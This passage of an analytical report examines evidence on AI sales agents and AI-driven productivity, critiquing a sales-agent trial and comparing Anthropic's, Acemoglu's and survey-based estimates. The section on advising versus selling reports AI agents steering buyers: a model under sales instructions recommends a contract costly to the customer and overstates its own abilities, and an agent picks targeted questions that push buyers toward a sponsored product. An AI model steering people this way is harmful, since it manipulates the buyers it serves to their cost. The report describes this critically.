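Some of the trial's results are hard to reconcile. If Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, the GPT-5.2 agent brought in about 6% less than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). Tannenbaum doesn't report this comparison. The loss is possible, since a greeting popped up after 25 seconds on product pages and may have annoyed visitors who didn't want help. But it would be an important finding, because many firms are installing agents built on general models.

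The two comparisons with GPT-5.2 don't fit together well either. The plan for the trial assumed that 8% of visitors would chat, that 8% of those would buy, and that 2.2% of all visitors would buy. On those assumptions, people who chat make about 29% of all purchases:

**8% × 8% ÷ 2.2% = 29%**

If Javo sold to 21.6% more of them, total purchases would rise by about 6%. For revenue to rise by 16.9%, their orders would also have to be about 30% larger. Assuming the roughly 11% conversion measured on the sites with human staff, total purchases would still rise by only 9%.

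The visitor counts are also odd. The design gave Javo and the GPT-5.2 agent equal shares, but Javo had about 5.6 million visitors and the other agent 5.7 million. With this many people, random assignment would almost never produce a gap above 10,000. Some visits may have dropped out when the trial excluded data from two sites with recording errors. The gap suggests a problem in the assignment or the records, but it is too small to explain the revenue result. Even if the extra 2% of visitors bought nothing, they would lower revenue per visitor by only 2%.

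Outsiders can check little of this. The trial had no public registration or independent statistical review, although an appendix lists deviations from a "Registered Plan". Javo would count as equivalent to human staff if it fell short of them by at most 10% according to the methods, or 7% according to the abstract. It meets both limits, but without a public registration readers can't tell which was set first.

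Only 21 of the 100 sites agreed to be named, and many of the 100 came through Tannenbaum's clients and contacts. The site list published with the paper gives each site's traffic and earlier conversion, but an outside analyst would need each visitor's group and purchases, with names removed, to recalculate the results. Until someone examines those records, the trial is weaker evidence than the experiments at the cross-border retailer, despite its size and more recent models.

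### Advising a buyer and selling to one

According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A merchant's agent exists to sell the merchant's products, whereas a buyer's assistant should be willing to recommend a competitor's product or no purchase at all. The same underlying model can do either job, depending on its instructions and training.

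Tannenbaum argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026) that general assistants mostly behave like advisers. None of GPT-5.4's answers to 221 prompts asking for a recommendation contained a phrase such as "book a demo" or "add to cart". Such phrases appeared in answers to 7 of 42 prompts that already used words like "buy" or "order". Counting these phrases doesn't measure how well the model could sell if asked.

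A small test then gave GPT-5-nano the same five product choices with two sets of instructions, one for a truthful assistant and one for a responsible sales representative. With the sales instructions, all five answers proposed a concrete next step, up from two. Three answers clearly recommended the right product under both sets of instructions. The number of answers offering something the model couldn't do, such as shipping a cable, rose from two to four with the sales instructions.

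One customer in the test needed an office but might outgrow it after six months. The customer had to choose between a six-month contract and a 24-month contract with a lower monthly price. With the sales instructions, the model recommended the 24-month contract. If the monthly prices were $1,000 and $800, a customer who had to leave after six months would pay $6,000 under the six-month contract but could owe $19,200 under the 24-month one. The general assistant didn't clearly recommend either contract, which was unhelpful but didn't steer the customer toward the larger expense.

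Five invented cases can't show how often this happens, and chance could explain the differences. GPT-5-nano was also a small model. Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because the paper presents specialised sales agents like Javo as the solution. The paper calls the Javo trial "independent", although Tannenbaum also wrote the paper on that trial.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports another simulation, in which a shopping agent asked a question before a model chose among products, one of which was sponsored. With a neutral question, the model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases. With a question targeted to favour that product, it did so in 28. All 12 additional choices were worse for the simulated buyer. A softer version of the targeted question, which asked about the relevant features on both sides, changed none of the choices.

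A seller can therefore steer a buyer by choosing which questions to ask, without saying anything false. An agent selling offices might ask about the monthly budget but not about how long the customer expects to stay. Asking about needs is also part of good selling, and Javo asked about them before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent. The trial checked for false claims and pressure tactics, but neither check would catch a one-sided choice of questions.

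Training an agent to follow a shop's rules may also reduce its sales. In a test with simulated customers, a version of Javo without this training scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling, slightly above the full version's 7.01. In a separate test of handling retail tasks within store policy, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version. A company that judged its agent only by sales might choose the version that broke more rules.

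Returns and cancellations did not rise in the Javo trial, which is some evidence that customers were satisfied. These measures would be of little use for an enterprise contract, because a business that signs for three years usually can't send the product back after a month. Its dissatisfaction may not appear in the seller's figures until it declines to renew.

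## From hours saved by sellers to national productivity

The retail experiments measured what AI added to one shop's sales, but a country's productivity depends on the hourly output of all its workers. The best national figures on sales staff come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. In spring 2026, sales workers reported time savings equal to about 43 minutes of a 40-hour week. Economists and AI companies have used time savings to produce estimates for the whole economy, which differ more than tenfold.

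### Hours that US sales workers report saving

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, report the share of working hours that people think AI saves them. They ask respondents who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Respondents choose a bracket, from less than one hour to more than four. People who didn't use AI count as saving nothing, because the figure is a share of everyone's hours. If 40% of a group save 5% of their time and the rest don't use AI, the group saves 2%.

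| | Sales workers | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Early 2025 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2025 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Late 2025 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The series for all workers rises fairly steadily to about 52 minutes a week, but the series for sales workers falls by more than half in the summer of 2025. Small samples explain some of this fall. Each round has about 3,500 employed people with a known occupation, so if one in ten works in sales, the sales figure comes from about 350 people. But if individual savings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the margin of error is only about 0.3 points either way, too small to explain the full 1.3-point fall.

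A change in the survey may have contributed to the fall. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, added questions about detailed work tasks in August 2025, the same quarter as the fall. Savings in business and financial jobs rose from 1.8% to 2.5% that quarter. If the researchers also began classifying occupations differently, they may have moved some heavy users out of the sales category. In that case, the rise from 1.0% to 1.8% since then would be a better guide to the trend than the whole series.

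The larger problem for enterprise sales is that the category includes cashiers and shop assistants, who rarely write proposals. Suppose a quarter of the category's workers sell from a desk. If the others save 0.5% of their time, the desk-based sellers must save 5.7%, or more than two hours a week, to bring the average to 1.8%. If the others save 1.3%, the desk-based sellers need to save only 3.3%, about the same as business and financial workers in early 2026. Both figures are well above the saving from AWS's account summaries, but the summaries were one tool among many.

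The survey could also miss some savings, because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as a summary that appears automatically in the CRM system. Its top bracket also counts someone who saves ten hours the same as someone who saves five. But the reported savings are still workers' own guesses about how long a task would have taken, with the same weaknesses as Microsoft's survey of its sellers.

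In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. For time savings to average 2.2% across all workers, these users must save at least 4.8% of their time, or nearly two hours a week. Bick and colleagues find that the hours each user spends with AI at work have hardly changed since late 2024, so the growth in total savings probably comes mainly from new users.

### An estimate from 100,000 conversations

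Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arrived at a much larger effect by starting with individual tasks in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). For each of 100,000 conversations from its chat service, the company had Claude estimate how long a competent professional with the necessary background would need for the task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude, including time to read and think. By these estimates, AI cut the average time per task by about 80%, from 84 minutes to 17.

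The savings were even larger for some tasks that sellers do. Compiling information from reports, which resembles account research, took about 95% less time, and writing invoices, memos and similar documents took 87% less.

Nobody timed this work, so the result depends on how accurately Claude can estimate how long it takes. Anthropic first found that Claude gave similar estimates when the question was worded differently, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The more useful test compared Claude's estimates with the hours developers had recorded for 1,000 software tasks. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

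A correlation shows whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but it would be the same if Claude doubled every estimate. Anthropic reports that Claude did tend to overestimate, especially for short tasks. If the average task takes 42 minutes by hand instead of the estimated 84, finishing it in 17 saves 60% of the time, not 80%. The test also covered only software tasks and only the time without AI. Anthropic did not check the estimates of time spent with Claude against recorded times.

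Those estimates are probably too low, because they leave out work done after the conversation ends. A seller who gets a draft proposal from Claude may spend another 25 minutes checking the prices and correcting the customer's requirements. That would raise the total to 42 minutes and reduce the saving to 50%. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to none, or even a loss of time. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, presumably ones it does well.

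The two sources can be reconciled. Cutting a task from 84 minutes to 17 saves 67 minutes, so fewer than two such tasks a week would account for the nearly two hours saved by the average AI user in the national survey. That average may reflect large savings on a few tasks or smaller savings on many.

### From one task to 1.8% a year

To extend the result to the whole economy, Anthropic matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation. Claude estimated how much of the working week each task takes. Anthropic then weighted each saving by the task's share of the week and the occupation's share of all US wages, and added up the results, assuming no savings on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. The total is a one-off rise in labour productivity of about 18%. Anthropic assumes AI will take ten years to reach the whole economy, so it spread the rise over that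 period, which gives 1.8% a year. US labour productivity has grown by about that much a year since 2019, so growth would roughly double.

Anthropic does not present this estimate as a forecast. The estimate assumes universal adoption and that AI stays at its 2025 level for a decade, although that level is already out of date.

The arithmetic contains another assumption that matters for sales. Anthropic measures each saving as a logarithm, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) rather than 0.8. A total of 18% is therefore equivalent to an 80% saving on tasks that make up about 11% of wages:

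**11.2% × 1.61 = 18%**

The logarithm is right if people respond by doing much more of the tasks that have become faster. If they do the same amount of every task as before, they save 11.2% × 80%, or 9% of their time, and output per hour rises by just under 10%. Sellers are probably closer to the second case, because researching a customer in a fifth of the time is of limited use if they still have to hold the same meetings.

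In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted the estimate, multiplying each saving by the success rate to account for tasks that Claude failed to complete. Claude itself again judged whether it had succeeded. In the full report, the researchers also calculated what would happen if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest of the job.

| Added to annual labour productivity growth | Based on chat conversations | Based on business use through the API |
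|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Adjusted for failed tasks | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Adjusted for failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The adjustment for failures still slightly overstates the time saved. Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college degree, and multiplying an 80% saving by 66% gives 53%. But someone whose attempt fails has already spent 17 minutes on it and must then spend 84 minutes doing the job by hand. The expected time is therefore 17 + 34% × 84, or about 45 minutes, a saving of 46% before counting any time spent checking.

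The 1.8 points in the newer report do not independently confirm the first estimate. The new sample of a million conversations included many rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide how common a task must be to count. It chose a minimum of 200 conversations because that reproduced the earlier result. With a minimum of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Rare tasks therefore affect the estimate more than all the failures do, and it is hard to know whether 15 conversations in a million mean that AI can speed up a task for everyone who does it.

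Matching conversations to occupations also causes errors. A seller who asks Claude to polish a proposal looks much like an editor, because the software usually has the text but not the person's job. Bick and colleagues report that more than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Sellers' savings may therefore be attributed to editors, who earn a much smaller share of national wages.

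Anthropic (2026) reported in June that people increasingly use Claude as an agent for long tasks, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture this use. An estimate based on today's work might be much higher, but it would be even harder to tell from a transcript how long the work would have taken a person.

### Adding up the savings in sales

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule that makes it easier to see where such totals come from:

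**Aggregate gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of total cost × proportional saving)**

If a task accounts for 2% of all costs in the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, national productivity rises by about 0.2%. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem. The task's share of costs limits the gain, much as a task's share of the week limits how much time one seller can save. Bick and colleagues add the adoption rate as a third factor, because firms that don't use the tool save nothing.

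The table is based on the assumptions that selling costs 5% of GDP, the share Manzoor and colleagues give for sales activities, and that all of that spending pays for sellers' time. In Salesforce's 2024 survey, sellers spent 37% of their week on research, planning, data entry and proposals. The table starts with Anthropic's figure of an 80% time saving on all four tasks, then adds one correction at a time.

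| Assumption | Saving in sellers' time | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller uses AI and saves 80% on these tasks | 29.6% | 1.48% |
| Only 45% of sellers use it | 13.3% | 0.67% |
| Review time reduces the saving to 50% | 8.3% | 0.42% |
| Sellers reuse half of the time saved | 4.2% | 0.21% |

The three corrections remove 86% of the gain. The rest is a one-off increase that would add about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years.

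The 45% is the share of US workers who use AI for any task in their job, and rates for particular tasks are lower. Adoption exceeds 20% in four in five occupations. Some detailed tasks in the survey, such as developing marketing plans, have rates above 50%, but none has a rate above 70%. If sales workers reused half of the 1.8% saving they report, the economy would gain less than 0.05%. The 1.8% includes cashiers, so it is probably too low for sellers who work at a desk.

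Saved time that sellers don't reuse could still raise national productivity, but only if they went home early and reported fewer hours.

Time savings add to a year's productivity growth only if they increase during that year. Across all US workers, reported savings were 2.2% of hours in spring 2026, up from 1.8% a year earlier. That increase, about 0.36 percentage points before rounding, could add the same amount to the year's growth, or half as much if workers used only half of the saved time for more work. Output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. AI time savings might explain between a twelfth and a sixth of that growth, too little to distinguish from the effects of other changes.

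### Why Acemoglu's estimate is lower

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's estimate for the same measure is 1.1% a year, or about 11% over the decade. This is about 16 times as large, although both estimates use the same adding-up rule.

Part of the difference is how much work AI affects. Acemoglu multiplies a cost saving of about 14% by the roughly 4.6% of all tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. Anthropic's total is equivalent to an 80% saving on about 11% of wages. The share of work therefore explains a factor of about 2.4, and the size of the saving explains nearly 7.

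Acemoglu's savings figures come from early experiments with writing and support staff, who used much weaker models but whose output was measured. Anthropic's cover newer models and a far wider range of work, but the times are a model's estimates. For sellers in 2026, 14% may well be too low for drafting an account plan, since even the cautious reading of one AWS account manager's experience gave 37.5%. But for the higher estimate to be right, the tasks where a seller saves 80% would have to make up a tenth of all paid work, and everyone would have to use AI and hardly check its output. Better models make all three conditions more likely, but so far they have done the least to reduce checking.

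### What executives report

A survey of company finances could show whether saved hours have turned into output. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 senior finance executives in late 2025 how AI had changed their firms. Asked directly, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025. The researchers then calculated a second figure from the same executives' other answers:

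**Implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI**

This gave only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected gains of 3.0% when asked directly, and their answers about revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues call this a productivity paradox and think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements. The evidence is that the perceived gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure was a forecast by people who already believed that AI was working. The gap would look the same if employees had saved time and not reused it, or if executives had overestimated the benefits. The lower figure is also based on executives' guesses about how much of their firm's revenue growth is due to AI, rather than on company accounts. Microsoft could not establish this for its own sellers, even with data on 24,000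 of them.

The same executives expected AI to have little effect on the number of jobs. Weighted to represent the US economy, their answers implied about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of employment, with a margin of error of roughly 240,000. Large firms expected cuts and small ones expected slight growth. When describing AI's effects on particular roles, executives mentioned replacing sales work about three times for every ten mentions of improving it. For office and administrative support, they mentioned replacement twice as often as improvement. These are counts of mentions, so a firm that expects to cut one sales post counts the same as one that expects to cut a thousand.

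Bain's *AI Won't Transform Your Go-to-Market Until You Transform the Work* (2026) draws on a January survey of 1,125 sales and marketing leaders in 40 countries. More than 90% of their organisations were experimenting with AI, but most did not yet see meaningful productivity gains. Bain, which sells advice on reorganising sales teams, concludes that firms need to reorganise their sales work.

Bain's main evidence is that "winners" got twice as much revenue growth from AI as "laggards". It defines winners as firms in the top quarter of revenue growth for their industry and region that also exceed their profit targets. Fast-growing firms have more growth to attribute to AI, whatever caused it. Firms also can't all become winners by following the winners' methods, because three-quarters of them will always be outside the top quarter.

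Bain also reports that, in its work with clients, search tools that answer staff questions increased selling time by 25% to 35%. For a seller who spends 16 hours a week selling, that would be 4 to 5.6 more hours, at least five times the average saving in the national survey. Automated lead generation gave clients about 20% more leads but only about 1% more revenue.

Technology firms' sales hiring has slowed, but AI may not be the cause. Bain's *The New Sales Productivity Equation* (2026) reports that this hiring grew by 18% between 2017 and 2022 (about 3.4% a year) and has grown by less than 1% a year since. The slowdown began around the time ChatGPT came out, before firms could have given such tools to most of their sellers. Companies in Bain's survey now put relatively more money into AI and automation and less into new sellers, which might keep hiring low even if something else slowed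 it first.

### Sales taken from rivals

Revenue is a risky basis for national estimates because one firm's extra sale may be another's loss. Suppose two software firms compete for 100 customers, each of whom will sign one $100,000 contract. At first, each firm wins 50. The first firm then gives its sellers an AI tool and wins 60, which raises its revenue by 20%, while the second falls to 40. Total sales haven't changed, yet a study comparing the two firms would find that the one with AI earned 50% more. If the second firm then buys the same tool and wins its customers back, both firms return to their original revenue but now also pay for a licence.

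The same limit applies to the gains in earlier sections. If every supplier of office software raised its revenue by the 9.4% that separates Microsoft's heavy and light Copilot users, customers would have to spend 9.4% more on office software. In the third year of Forrester's medium scenario, the composite company sells an extra $173.7 million. If four-fifths of that came from competitors, total sales in its market would rise by only $34.7 million, but the company's return on investment would not change.

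In the executive survey, implied productivity gains for 2026 were about 1.1 percentage points larger at firms that invested in AI mainly to reach or serve customers better. Investing to cut labour costs had no clear connection with productivity. Better service may well create value, but it also helps a firm take customers from rivals. Baslandze and colleagues warn that their revenue-based measure can also rise when a firm charges higher prices for the same output.

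Still, the economy can gain when a sale moves from one firm to another. Suppose two firms each offer a customer software for $100,000, and the first firm's would save the customer $150,000 while its rival's would save $120,000. If the first firm wins the deal because its seller has read the customer's records properly, the two firms' combined revenue is unchanged, but the customer is $30,000 better off. This gain appears in the customer's costs, not in sales figures, so studies of sellers don't measure it. A persuasive tool can also leave the customer worse off, as the targeted questions did in the shopping simulation.

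Lower selling costs are a real gain too, whoever wins the sale. If five firms each spend 40 hours answering a tender and AI reduces that to 20, together they save 100 hours, worth about $8,400 at Forrester's hourly cost. Four of the five still lose, but their staff can use the saved time for other work. Unlike extra revenue, these hours can be added up across competing firms.

The saving lasts only if firms don't use it to compete harder. If quicker responses lead ten firms to bid instead of five, the firms still spend 200 hours in total, and the buyer has twice as many proposals to read. Some buyers would find a better supplier among the extra five. A buyer could get much of that benefit and keep most of the saving by picking five firms from short summaries before asking for full proposals.
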